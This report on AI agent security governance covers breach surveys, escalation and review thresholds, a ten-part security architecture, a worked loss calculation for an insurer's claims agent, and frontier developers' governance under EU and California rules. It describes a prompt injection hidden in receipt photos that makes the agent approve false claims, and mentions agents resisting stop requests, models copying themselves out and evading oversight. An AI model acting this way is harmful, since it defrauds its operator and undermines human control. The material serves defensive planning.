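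The Cloud Security Alliance, a cloud security non-profit, found that 46% of organisations with comprehensive AI policies reported early adoption of AI agents, compared with 25% of those with partial guidelines and 12% of those still writing a policy. Good governance may give companies the confidence to use AI, or companies that adopt agents first may write policies because they need them. In either case, the survey presents wider use as a success, but it also gives attackers more to attack. Google sells AI and cloud services, so it gains when companies see governance as a route to adoption.

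IBM's study is the only one of the four based on breaches. The Ponemon Institute, a research company, did the fieldwork, and IBM, which sells security products, paid for it and analysed the results. Every organisation in the study had suffered a breach between March 2025 and February 2026, so there were no unbreached organisations for comparison. ComplexDiscovery's *Policy without control* (2026), a detailed review of the report, adds that the researchers picked the sample by judgement and estimated costs without using the organisations' financial records.

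In the study, 92% of organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. About 60% of all the breached organisations also lacked them, since only 40% applied access controls to their AI models and data. If the two questions measured the same thing, the difference suggests a link between missing controls and AI-related breaches, but a much weaker one than the 92% figure suggests on its own.

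Only 19% of organisations reported that their governance and security teams worked together on AI. Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI* (2026) quotes IBM's warning that a lack of collaboration "could lead to blind spots". The warning is plausible, but 19% may be an underestimate, because respondents could choose several answers from a list and some may have coordinated without ticking that box.

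The other result concerns DevSecOps, the practice of building security work into software development, which is the closest thing in the study to embedded management. It was associated with breach costs $253,805 below average, the largest difference among the factors associated with lower costs. That is about 5% of the average cost of $4.99 million. (Security Management gives the average as $6 million, which is IBM's figure for malicious attacks that used AI.) The study looked at each factor separately, so companies that practise DevSecOps may have had lower costs because they were better run in other ways. Embedding might also reduce the number of breaches, but this can't be tested with a sample that includes only breached companies.

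### A protected right to escalate

Neither the breach studies nor the surveys compare particular ways of combining embedded and separate work, so a company has to choose by what each would cost and which weakness it would correct. The cheapest option is to let anyone in a team take a concern to the CISO, with the disputed permission switched off until the CISO replies. This right is of little use if the head of purchasing can respond by cutting that person's bonus. The company therefore needs a second rule, such as requiring someone outside the department to approve any dismissal, transfer or poor appraisal of a person who has escalated a concern in the past year. A concern about the CISO's own agents should go to the chief audit executive.

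The main drawbacks of escalation are delay and the demand on senior people's time. If the retailer's staff escalated 40 concerns a year and each took the CISO two hours, she would spend about two working weeks on them. Some people will also escalate concerns to win ordinary arguments. The company can accept that, because people who wait until they are certain of a disaster will probably escalate it too late.

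This arrangement suits companies of any size, as long as someone is outside the team. In a company of 15 people, where everyone reports to the founder, that person might be an outside adviser or a non-executive director. But the right helps only when somebody in the team recognises the danger, so it is not enough for agents that can move large sums of money.

### Central rules and local decisions below a threshold

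A central office can write the rules and leave small decisions to the teams. At the retailer, the thresholds might look like this:

| What the agent could do after the change | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Read internal documents that contain no personal data | The team |
| Read outside material, or draft messages for a person to send | The team, which records its reasons |
| Prepare payments, edit any supplier's details, or read more than 1,000 customer records | A central reviewer |
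| Anything beyond the board's limits | The board's risk committee |

The thresholds apply to everything the agent could do after the change, across all its accounts. Supplier details include phone numbers.

The main benefit is that scarce reviewers can spend their time on dangerous requests. Suppose the retailer's teams make 400 requests a year and each review takes half a day. Reviewing them all would take 200 days, nearly a full working year for one person. If 340 requests fall below the threshold for central review, the other 60 take 30 days.

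Someone still has to check that teams classify their requests honestly. If teams have wrongly kept ten of the 340 for themselves, a random check of 17 has only about a 40% chance of finding any of them. Checking 68 would raise the chance to about 90% and bring the reviewer's total to 64 days, still less than a third of the time needed to review everything. She should also look for requests that fall just below a threshold, especially several from the same team.

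This design suits medium-sized and large companies with many agents of differing importance. The university study offers some indirect support, since central decisions were associated with fewer breaches, especially where systems varied most. A company with three agents can review every request, so it doesn't need thresholds. Where one wrong decision could exceed the company's risk capacity, the threshold should be low enough that the central reviewer reviews almost every request.

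### Specialists whom the CISO appoints and pays

A company can place a security specialist in its purchasing team but have the CISO hire her, set her pay and decide on her promotion, so that the head of purchasing can't punish her for objecting.

The obvious cost of embedding specialists is their salaries. Suppose eight teams run the retailer's 20 agents, and each specialist costs £90,000 a year. One per team would cost £720,000 a year, more than three times the £200,000 the retailer can expect to lose annually through those agents. Two specialists covering four teams each would cost £180,000 and would have to prevent 90% of the losses to pay for themselves. They would also do little about the agents' shared dependence on one supplier. The retailer might therefore place one specialist with the two or three teams whose agents can move money, and let the other teams ask her for help.

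A less obvious risk is that the team stops trusting her, sees her as the CISO's informant and no longer invites her to meetings. The head of purchasing should be able to comment on whether her advice is practical and prompt, but the CISO should ignore complaints that are really just about her saying no.

Placing specialists in teams suits large companies, and smaller ones where a single AI system could cause a very large loss. A company with dozens of teams could test whether the specialists help by randomly choosing half the teams to get them first, then having outside testers attack both halves' agents six months later. This would be better evidence of causation than any of the four surveys, although the retailer, with eight teams, could detect only a very large difference.

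### Rotation

Moving specialists between teams keeps them from growing too loyal to any one team, but the company loses knowledge with each move. If a specialist needs three months to learn a team's systems, she spends a quarter of a one-year posting learning them, a sixth of an 18-month posting and a twelfth of a three-year posting. Frequent moves may also do direct harm. The early version of Kwon and colleagues' study linked higher turnover among IT executives to more breaches, though losing an executive disrupts a company more than moving a specialist between teams.

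A company with at least four or five specialists could reasonably compromise by posting each one to a team for about two years, with a short overlap at each handover. It should stagger the moves so that no more than one team at a time has a newcomer, and avoid moving anyone just before a launch. A company with two specialists could leave them where they are and have each review the other's riskiest system every quarter. This takes a few days a year and still provides a reviewer with no personal ties to the team.

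### Internal audit as the CISO's outside checkers

Some organisations cannot afford a separate team of security reviewers. In *Natural Allies*, the CISO of a public transport authority describes relying on internal audit for the independent checks that federal rules require. He calls it "a free service" and uses the findings to plan his next few years of work. Security staff and auditors also divide the most important systems between them. If security staff examine two of the top five, auditors may take the other three.

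The service is free to the CISO, but it takes the auditors' time away from other audits. The auditors need enough technical knowledge to find real faults, and they must only test and report if they are to stay independent.

The arrangement suits a small or medium-sized organisation with a competent IT auditor and AI systems of moderate risk. It suits fast-changing agents less well, because an audit usually comes after the team has granted access. If the retailer used it for the purchasing agent, someone else outside the purchasing team would still have to approve access to bank details before launch.

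## What an AI security architecture contains

Every way of combining embedded and separate work relies on information and powers that someone must set up in advance. A central reviewer cannot examine an agent she has never heard of, and a specialist who notices an attack can do little if she cannot stop the payments. An *AI security architecture* is the set of parts that supply this information and these powers, together with the links between them. The parts include a list of AI systems, alarms, and people with authority to switch an agent off. The links carry information or authority from one part to another. For example, a rule might send an alarm to the person who can switch the agent off.

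A company can have every part of a security architecture and still be poorly protected if the parts aren't connected. Suppose its monitoring software detects strange payments by an AI agent at 2 a.m. and sends an alert to an inbox that nobody opens until nine. The software works, and whoever opens the inbox can stop the agent at once, but by then the attacker has had seven hours to use it.

### Ten parts and their links

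A company that lets AI agents act on its behalf needs a security architecture with ten parts. One of them, the *decision gate*, is a fixed point where an AI system must stop until a named person or body approves. A small company could describe all ten parts on a page or two and make one person responsible for several of them.

| Part | What it passes on | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
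| Inventory of AI systems | Each system's owner, accounts and supplier, to all the other parts | Nobody reviews, watches or can stop the systems that are missing from the list |
| Risk tiers | The amount of scrutiny each system needs, to the gates and auditors | Reviewers spend as long on a meeting summariser as on an agent that pays money |
| Decision gates | Approvals and their conditions, to the permission system | Teams launch first and ask later |
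| Identities and permissions | A separate account with fixed limits, to monitoring and shutdown | Staff cannot tell the agent's actions from a person's, or cut off one without the other |
| Supplier terms | Notice of changes and incidents, to the gates and the incident team | A supplier's update makes the security tests out of date and nobody knows |
| Monitoring | Alarms, to a person on duty | An attack continues until a customer or a bank complains |
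| Power to shut down | A stopped system, to the incident team | Staff watch the losses grow while they look for a manager |
| Incident response | Causes and losses, to the people who set limits | The company restarts the agent with the same weakness |
| Audit | Test results, to the board | The board has only the account of the people who run the system |
| Reports to the board | The board's decisions on limits and budgets, back to the other parts | The board cannot tell whether anyone keeps to its limits |

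Missing links between parts of the architecture are harder to notice than missing parts, because each department can show that its own part is in order. Suppose a company puts an agent that sorts customers' emails in the lowest risk tier, and six months later an engineer lets it pay small claims. The company chose the right tier at the time and the engineer had the authority to grant the permission, but the agent now pays out money with only the scrutiny meant for sorting emails. The permission system could prevent this by refusing payment rights to any agent in a low tier.

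### What the main frameworks supply

A company can draw these parts from existing guidance. The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is a voluntary set of 13 principles, grouped into five phases of a system's life: design, development, deployment, maintenance and end of life. The European standards body ETSI used it as the basis for a European standard, EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), which keeps the same principles and phases. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt the standard and withdraw any conflicting ones.

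Both texts assign duties by role. "Developers" create or adapt AI systems, "system operators" put them to use, and "data custodians" control the data. An insurer that rents a language model and builds a claims agent around it is both a developer and a system operator, so it cannot assume that all the developer's duties fall on the model's supplier.

However, these roles describe organisations, and a company still has to decide which of its own people will do the work. ETSI requires the insurer to test its agent before deployment, but does not specify whether the head of claims, the CISO or an outside firm should run the tests. The standard also does not provide for risk tiers or reports to the board, or give a named person the power to shut a system down.

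The standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It requires operators to log what the system and its users do, but only recommends that they analyse the logs for signs of an attack. It also requires them to test before deployment, but only recommends that they use independent testers. An insurer that did the minimum could therefore keep complete logs and not read them until a customer complained. A company that adopts the standard would do well to treat both recommendations as requirements for any agent that handles money.

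The US equivalent, *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), is still a preliminary NIST draft. It applies the agency's general Cybersecurity Framework, which lists 106 outcomes that a security programme should achieve, to AI. The draft comments on what AI changes about each outcome and gives it a priority from 1 (highest) to 3. For securing AI systems, separate identities and tightly limited permissions get a 1, and software inventories get a 2. Incident plans and the assignment of responsibilities get a 3, which the draft calls "foundational" rather than low priority.

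Megas and colleagues want a human to answer for what an AI system does, but leave each organisation to decide who. NIST may not fill this gap soon. It received more than 1,400 comments on the draft, and it reported that participants at its January workshop still had open questions about accountability. They also asked NIST to avoid overly specific guidelines because the technology changes so quickly. In mid-November 2026, NIST's page for the project, now called *Cyber SI Profile*, still listed the comments as under review and had no newer draft. Companies can use the draft for ideas, but should not base contracts or audits on its exact wording.

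ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, comes closest to addressing who does what. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines by which an organisation controls its use of AI. Top management must assign responsibilities, and the organisation must assess its AI risks, run internal audits and review the results. The standard covers all AI risks, including unfair treatment of customers, so security is only part of it. An independent body can certify that a company meets the standard, which makes it useful for judging suppliers. But the certificate concerns the management system and does not show how an agent would respond to a hidden instruction.

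These frameworks are right to leave the names blank, because a bank and a company of 15 people could not use the same ones. The smaller company can use ETSI's requirements as a checklist and write one person's name beside each. It then has to add anything missing from the list and set numerical limits, such as how much an agent may spend and how quickly someone must be able to stop it.

### The worst loss from one attack

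Suppose an insurer's AI agent reads customers' emails, checks their claims against their policies and pays the valid ones. It can pay up to £5,000 per claim and make up to 60 payments an hour. Claims staff review its payments at the end of each eight-hour shift. The board has decided that no single attack may cost the company more than £250,000. The figures are invented.

An attacker discovers that a certain hidden instruction in a photographed receipt makes the agent approve a false claim. This is a prompt injection, and it works every time, so he sends it again and again from different addresses. The most he can steal is

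payment limit × payments per hour × hours until someone stops the agent

which is £5,000 × 60 × 8 = £2.4 million, nearly ten times the board's limit. The insurer can reduce any of the three numbers.

| Design | Payment limit | Payments per hour | Hours | Worst loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | £5,000 | 60 | 8 | £2,400,000 |
| Faster detection only | £5,000 | 60 | 2 | £600,000 |
| Fewer payments only | £5,000 | 10 | 8 | £400,000 |
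| Lower payment limit only | £500 | 60 | 8 | £240,000 |
| All three changes | £500 | 10 | 2 | £10,000 |

Better monitoring alone leaves a possible loss of more than twice the board's limit. Lowering the payment limit is enough by itself to keep the loss within the board's limit, but only just. The eight hours have to include the time it takes to stop the agent after someone notices the attack. If stopping it takes another 30 minutes, the loss is £500 × 60 × 8.5 = £255,000, which exceeds the board's limit. With all three changes, the loss would stay within that limit despite any single delay of this kind.

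The changes would add staff costs. If the agent receives 200 claims a day, 80 of them for more than £500, and a person needs six minutes to decide each of those 80, the work will take eight hours a day, or roughly one full-time job. At £40,000 a year, the new design would be worth its cost if it prevented the original worst loss about once in 60 years. The insurer would have to change the original design anyway, because it breaks the board's limit.

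At a weekend, an attack may also go unnoticed for longer than two hours. If it starts at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody looks until 9 a.m. on Monday, the agent can make 10 payments an hour for 63 hours, which at £500 each comes to £315,000. The insurer could add a daily limit of £25,000, after which the agent must wait for a person. The attacker could then take at most £100,000 over the four days from Friday to Monday. The remaining 120 claims a day average £150, or £18,000 in total, so the limit would rarely delay honest customers.

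The formula covers stolen payments but not customers' medical details, which the agent could reveal in a single email, so the insurer needs a separate limit on the records the agent can read. The formula also works only if the payment limits hold. The payment system has to enforce them, because hidden text could override limits that exist only in the agent's instructions.

### Before the agent can pay anyone

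The architecture starts with an entry in the inventory. The claims agent's entry should show that the head of claims owns the risk, which model and version the agent uses, which accounts it holds, what it can read and do, and when someone last tested it. ETSI also requires the inventory to cover the connections between systems. The insurer will need that information if it later finds a flaw in the program that opens email attachments and has to identify which agents use it.

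Such lists go out of date quickly, and Megas and colleagues point out that AI built into purchased software can be hard to identify. They also suggest labelling the traffic on a company's network as coming from people, from ordinary automated programs, from AI tools or from outside. An insurer that did this could look for AI traffic from systems missing from its list.

An agent's tier should depend on what it can do and whose text it reads. An agent that reads emails from strangers and can make payments belongs in the top tier, however well it has behaved. Like the retailer's approval thresholds, tiers let reviewers spend most of their time on the few most dangerous systems.

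The claims agent then has to pass a gate before the team builds it, before it receives real customers' emails, before its first payment and before any later increase in its access. ETSI supports several of these gates by requiring a documented assessment of the business need and the security risks before the decision to create a system, and a reassessment of the risks whenever someone adds or changes a setting. At the payment gate, the head of claims would submit the loss calculation and the results of repeated attacks on the current version. The CISO's reviewer would approve the request, refuse it or attach conditions. A request that broke the board's limit would go to the risk committee.

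The payment system should issue the agent's credentials only after the reviewer has recorded her approval. Otherwise, a team with a deadline can skip the review and launch the agent.

The agent also needs its own account. If it shared a login with the 40 people in the claims department, the logs would not show which payments the agent had made, and the insurer could stop it only by locking out all 40. Megas and colleagues recommend unique identities so that a company can trace each action to the AI system that took it. The account should carry only the permissions the job requires. The claims agent needs to pay money into the bank account already on a customer's policy, so the insurer can deny it the right to add a new one. An attacker would then have to hold a policy or take over a customer's bank account to collect anything.

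People approve claims above £500, but this control can also fail. A hidden instruction could make the agent's summary of a claim look convincing, so the handler also needs to see the customer's original documents and the policy. Under ETSI's standard, a company that relies on human oversight to control a risk must also build and maintain technical measures that support that oversight. The insurer could meet this requirement by opening the original documents automatically beside the summary.

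Whether these tests stay valid depends on the supplier's terms. The insurer should ask for advance notice of changes to the model, the right to stay on a fixed version while it repeats its tests, prompt warning of security incidents, and an emergency contact who can help at night. ETSI only recommends that developers offer customers previews or fixed versions, so the contract has to require them. A small insurer may be unable to negotiate with a large AI company, but it can still choose a supplier whose standard terms include fixed versions, and it can set lower limits for an agent whose model may change without warning.

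### While the agent is running

Monitoring has to use the three documented numbers to trigger an alarm that reaches someone. For the claims agent, useful warning signs include an hour at the maximum rate, several payments just below £500, and many claims with nearly identical receipts. The alarm should go to a named person on duty, and to a second person if the first does not answer within, say, ten minutes.

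A patient attacker could avoid all these alarms. One false £500 claim a day would look like ordinary business, and the losses would take 500 days to reach the board's limit. The insurer therefore also needs a check that can catch slow thefts. Suppose a claims handler re-examines 100 of the agent's payments each month, chosen at random. If one payment in 120 is false and she recognises false claims when she sees them, she has about a 57% chance of finding at least one in the first month and a 92% chance within three months, when the loss would be about £45,000.

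The person on duty must be able to stop the agent without asking the head of claims, who may be asleep or worried about her backlog. At the insurer, any claims supervisor or member of the security team could stop the agent, but only the head of claims and the CISO's reviewer together could restart it. Mistaken shutdowns will then be more common than mistaken restarts, which is preferable as long as the shutdowns cause little disruption.

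An insurer that uses an AI agent to pay claims needs another way to pay them when a supervisor stops the agent. If the agent handles 200 claims a day, people would need 20 hours to do the same work at six minutes a claim, so the insurer should have two or three trained staff it can call on. Without them, a supervisor who stops the agent on a false alarm leaves customers without money, and the next supervisor may hesitate to stop it.

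Stopping the agent means cancelling its credentials, because an attacker who controls what the agent reads may also influence how it responds to a request to stop. Someone must also hold any payments that the agent has approved but the bank has not yet sent. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends building ways to block or terminate an agent's activity quickly. The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy them.

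Once the agent has stopped, the incident team has to find the false claims, ask the banks to return the money, tell affected customers and any regulator, and learn how the attack worked. ETSI requires companies to write, test and maintain incident and recovery plans. Megas and colleagues suggest steps for AI, including reducing the model's access, tracing the problem in the logs and restoring an earlier version of the model. Restoring an earlier version may not help against a prompt injection, because that version may follow the same hidden instruction. Before restarting the agent, the insurer should change something the attack depended on, for example by sending all claims with photographed receipts to a person. It should then repeat the attack to test the change.

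The insurer can also use the loss calculation to decide who hears about an incident. A £12,000 theft on a staffed day is far below the board's limit, but the design should allow no more than £10,000, so one of the three numbers is wrong. The CISO should investigate the theft as a failed control even if the bank returns all the money. NIST, NSA and CISA also advise setting criteria for near-misses, which for the insurer might include a false claim that a handler caught by luck. They also recommend giving outsiders a way to report problems. A customer who receives a payment she never claimed, for example, may be the first person to notice an attack.

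### Who sets each number

The insurer should record who is responsible for each number in the loss calculation before staff get busy and are tempted to change one.

| Number | Who sets it | Who may change it | Who checks it | What the board hears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss limit: £250,000 per attack | The board | Only the board | Internal audit, by checking that the calculation includes every agent and account | Any design or incident that exceeds it |
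| Payment limit (£500), hourly rate (10) and daily total (£25,000) | The head of claims, with approval from the CISO's reviewer | The head of claims may lower them alone; the reviewer must approve an increase | Internal audit, by submitting claims that should exceed each limit | Every increase, with the new worst loss |
| Time to stop the agent: 2 hours | The CISO | The CISO may shorten it; a longer time needs a new loss calculation and the reviewer's approval | Someone outside the CISO's team, by running a drill | The slowest result since the last report |

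The payment limit, hourly rate and daily total are settings, and software can enforce them every time. The two hours are a prediction about how people will behave, so the insurer should rely more on the settings when it has a choice. The engineer who maintains the payment system could change a setting by mistake or under pressure, so the software should require a second person to confirm each change and should send the reviewer a record of it.

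Suppose a storm damages thousands of roofs, and the head of claims asks for limits of 60 payments an hour and £60,000 a day for one week. While staff are on duty, the worst loss would be £500 × 60 × 2 = £60,000. Over a weekend with nobody on duty, it would be four daily totals, or £240,000, which leaves only £10,000 to spare. The reviewer could approve the request on condition that someone is on duty all weekend and that the old limits return automatically after seven days. The head of claims gets an answer the same day because nobody has to argue about whether the risk is acceptable.

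The reviewer also has to consider other agents that use the same model, because one attack might work on all of them. If the insurer runs separate agents for home, motor and travel claims, each could lose £100,000 over a weekend under the normal limits. That is within the board's limit for one agent, but an attack on all three could lose £300,000. Someone has to add up the figures before they reach the board, for example through the chain of risk registers in Witte's draft NIST guide.

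The report can be short. For each agent in the top tier, the directors need the current worst loss beside their limit, the date and result of the last test, any increases since the last meeting, and any disagreement between the head of claims and the CISO. They also need the combined worst loss for agents that share a model. If the directors lower the limit, the head of claims must receive a new payment limit or hourly rate and a date by which it takes effect.

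### Will it become paperwork?

The ten parts of the architecture can easily become paperwork that doesn't change what an AI agent is able to do. For example, the head of claims could fill in a form for each gate, a reviewer could sign it and an auditor could confirm both signatures, but the agent could still pay £5,000 because nobody changed the setting. This is a real risk, since the IANS survey found that many organisations keep a register of approved AI tools but do not check it periodically. The forms also take time from people who might otherwise do the testing.

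Dropping the architecture would not help, because the insurer would still need to know who can stop the agent. Instead, the insurer can judge each part of the architecture by a test that requires more than good paperwork.

| Part | Test | Sign that the part does not work |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Compare it with AI suppliers' invoices and with the accounts that made payments last month | An AI system is missing from the list |
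| Risk tiers | Pick five low-tier systems and look up what their accounts can do today | One of them can move money |
| Decision gates | Try to launch a harmless test agent without approval | It goes live |
| Identities and permissions | Send the claims agent a claim for £501 | The agent pays it |
| Supplier terms | Ring the supplier's emergency contact on a Sunday | Nobody answers within an hour |
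| Monitoring | Send a series of false claims, with payment to an account the insurer owns | No alarm reaches a person in time |
| Power to shut down | Run a timed drill | Stopping the agent takes longer than the loss calculation assumes |
| Incident response | Ask for a list of every payment the agent made since its last update | The team needs days to produce it |
| Audit | Plant a known fault before the audit | The auditor does not find it |
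| Reports to the board | Pick one figure and trace it back to the original test | Nobody can find the test |

The shutdown drill deserves the most attention because it tests several links at once. Someone outside the security team picks a date and tells only the chief executive and the finance director. That person then submits false claims, all payable to the insurer's own account, and records the time of each step.

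Suppose she starts at 9:00. The alarm sounds at 10:10, and the supervisor on duty reads it at 10:25. He spends 15 minutes wondering whether he is allowed to stop the agent, and the last payment leaves at 11:05. In those two hours and five minutes, a real attacker could have stolen up to about £10,400, which is far below the board's limit but slightly more than the design allows. The insurer could save 15 minutes at no cost by telling supervisors plainly that they may stop the agent, and perhaps 20 more by giving them one button that cancels the agent's credentials and holds its pending payments.

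A drill gives better evidence that the insurer can stop an agent than that it can detect an attack, because the tester chooses the false claims and a real attacker might choose ones that set off no alarm. The tester should vary the claims each time and have an outside specialist design some of them. Staff will respond faster if they expect a drill, so at least one a year should take place at night or over a weekend. The insurer should warn its bank in advance and limit the number of false claims, because the head of claims is unlikely to agree to another drill if one delays real customers' payments for a day.

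The same approach can reduce paperwork. Once a year, the CISO can ask the owner of each form which decision it changed that year. If the owner cannot name one, and no law or contract requires the form, the insurer can drop it for a trial period and spend the time saved on another drill. Before anyone removes a gate that has never refused a request, the reviewer can submit a deliberately dangerous request under a colleague's name to see whether her own department approves it.

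## How frontier AI developers organise their security

A company that rents an AI model can limit what an attacker gains by restricting what its agents may do, as the insurer did with its payment cap. A frontier AI developer needs such restrictions for its own agents, but it also has to protect the model itself, control how staff use models that nobody outside the company has examined, and answer for damage that its tests do to other people's systems.

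A company can cancel a stolen password, but it can't recall stolen model weights, and anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring. The thief may also make the model more capable than it was in the developer's tests. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how extra computing time, better tools and restricted data can each improve a finished model. In one example, a technique that uses more computing time let a small open model, Qwen3-4B, match OpenAI's larger o3-mini.

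Developers also use new models internally before release, for example to write code, so a decision gate at release comes too late to control this use. Gomez and colleagues found that outside checks on frontier developers mostly cover particular capabilities and safeguards, and largely omit internal use before release. Outsiders may therefore know least about a model while the developer is using it on its own systems.

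Testing how well a model can break into computers is itself risky, because the developer has to switch off the safeguards that normally stop the model from trying. In 2026 several models with their safeguards off reached real systems.

Goemans and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, conclude that rules should govern the organisation as well as each model. They accept that testing each model is still necessary.

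### Four responsibilities in the EU code

The EU's AI Act places binding duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning a risk of very large-scale harm, for example by helping someone build a chemical weapon. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way to show compliance, though following it is not conclusive proof. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the code's safety and security chapter the clearest account so far of what the EU expects from frontier developers.

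According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the EU AI Act's duties have applied to new general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to demand information, examine models and order recalls since 2 August 2026.

Commitment 8 of the code divides responsibility for systemic risk into four parts, which closely match the board and the three lines.

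| Responsibility | Who should hold it | Closest equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight of how the company manages the risk | A board committee or an independent council | The board |
| Ownership of the risk, including the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, and the managers below them | First line |
| Support and monitoring, including risk assessments | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products | Second line |
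| Assurance to the board that the arrangements are adequate | Someone such as a chief audit executive, with internal audit and outside help as appropriate | Third line |

The code combines embedded management with separate oversight. Suppose a developer's head of research wants a new model to run experiments overnight without supervision. She owns the risk and can't pass responsibility for it to a safety team. The chief risk officer, who has no research deadline to meet, assesses the risk. The chief audit executive later tells the board whether that assessment was sound.

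These assignments are a safe harbour. A developer that adopts them can presume it has met this part of the code, but it may divide the work differently if that suits its structure. Commitment 8 doesn't settle who prevails when the head of research and the chief risk officer disagree, so the company has to decide.

The European Commission also expects boards to oversee the resources these people receive, including staff, money, information and computing power. Without computing power, a risk officer can't repeat the research team's tests. The Commission's signs of a healthy risk culture include anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns, and an absence of retaliation against people who report concerns to the authorities.

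On security, a developer has to set a goal that specifies which attackers it intends to withstand, and explain to the EU's AI Office how its protections meet that goal. It must also report serious incidents:

- within two days if its model contributed to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- within five days for a serious cyber security breach, including the theft of weights or a model copying itself out
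- within ten days for a death
- within 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment

Each deadline starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement, so it will start earlier for a developer that searches its records carefully and may never start for one that rarely looks. The code partly corrects for this by committing developers to check outside sources, such as police reports and social media. A board could also set its own limit on how long an incident may go unnoticed.

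### What California requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026 and, unlike the EU code, is binding. Its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework and follow it.

The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. It must also cover the internal governance that ensures people carry out the framework, and the catastrophic risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The developer sends summaries of its assessments of internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. These summaries cover part of the period that outside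 checks tend to miss.

SB 53 lets developers design their own governance. It doesn't require a board committee, a separate risk officer or an auditor, so a developer could comply even if its head of research checked her own work, provided its framework described this honestly. The law does require large developers to give safety staff an anonymous way to report serious dangers, and to share those reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. It also bans retaliation against those staff.

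The two regimes also differ on what counts as an incident. California's SB 53 generally gives a developer 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life, but it counts the theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury. If spies copied a model's weights and nobody got hurt, the EU code's five-day deadline would apply but SB 53's would not. A developer that built its reporting procedure around SB 53 alone could therefore fail to report a theft that the EU code requires it to report.

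The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company in this group. Federal law could also override the statute. In October, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden a great deal of state law.

### Who can overrule whom

The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, compared the developers' published policies with the EU code. The comparison dates from November 2025 and uses that year's policies, so the table below may not show who decides today.

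| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to go ahead | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | OpenAI's leadership | "Appropriate corporate governance bodies", such as one of several internal councils |
| Who advises or monitors | The Responsible Scaling Officer | The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel | The AGI Safety Council |
| Who reviews the decision | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, before the company goes ahead | The board's Safety and Security Committee | The same councils |
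| Who can overrule whom | Unclear whether the board or the trust can veto | Leadership can reject the group's advice; the board committee can reverse leadership's decision | Unclear |
| Security audits | Required, with findings going to management | Regular audits by outside firms for models with high capability | Only an example of a possible safeguard |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is an independent group that elects some of Anthropic's directors. The Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of making sure that Anthropic's safety policy works. In 2025 that officer also shared the decision to go ahead, and so helped make the main decision in a process they were monitoring. The EU code allows an executive to monitor the risk only if they don't also run research or products.

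OpenAI had the clearest reporting chain of the three. Before the release of GPT-5, one team compiled test results for the Safety Advisory Group, which concluded that the "thinking" version had reached the company's "High" threshold and so needed stronger safeguards. After outsiders had attacked those safeguards, the team reported on them. But the group could only advise, so its influence depended on whether leadership listened and whether the board committee was willing to step in.

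A decision that a model needs no full assessment deserves as much scrutiny as a decision to release it, because skipping the assessment removes later checks. Anthropic made such a decision for Claude Sonnet 4.5, overseen by its Responsible Scaling Officer, because it judged that the model was not "notably more capable" than its predecessors. An auditor could test such decisions by running the full assessment on a sample of the exempted models.

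The Future of Life Institute describes no set role for the CISO in any of these release decisions. OpenAI has a CISO, Dane Stuckey, and Anthropic has a deputy CISO, Jason Clinton. None of the three companies has disclosed whether a security chief could stop a model's release or internal use because the protection of its weights was too weak.

Assurance was the weakest part of all three structures. Anthropic's policy sent security audit findings to management, whereas the EU code calls for assurance to reach the board. Gomez and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that there was little evidence of assurance over frontier developers' company-wide governance or whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

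Anthropic has since changed its policy, which it calls voluntary. The current version, 3.4, is dated 8 July 2026 (Anthropic, 2026) and was the third new version in ten weeks. Frequent revision helps a policy keep up with new models, but it also lets a company move a limit it is about to reach. Anthropic publishes a marked-up copy of each new version, so outsiders can at least see what changed. Its directors should also see which models were close to any limit that changed.

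Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers the security of model weights and a review done before staff use a model internally. It also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. That review may catch errors, but it can't count as independent assurance because the assessment is about Claude.

### The SL5 Standard

The EU code lets each developer choose, within limits, which attackers to prepare for, while the SL5 Standard is designed for the strongest. The term "Security Level 5" comes from a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, and means protection that could plausibly stop the top-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber powers. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn this definition into requirements. It is a preliminary, non-binding draft, dated March and published in May.

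The draft assumes an attacker with resources comparable to 1,000 people whose skills are years ahead of published knowledge. The attacker can take years and spend up to $1 billion on one operation, with the support of a state's infrastructure. Because such an attacker could recruit an employee or tamper with equipment before delivery, the draft covers five areas.

| Area | Main requirements | What the organisation has to do |
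|---|---|---|
| Network | No connection to outside networks; weights stay in isolated "enclaves" that run only approved code | Decide who really needs direct access to weights, and test all code before it enters |
| Physical | Shielded buildings with controlled entrances, based on US rules for intelligence sites | Plan and build the sites years ahead |
| Machine | Chips that protect the model even if the computer around them is compromised | Persuade chip makers to add features while they are still designing the chip |
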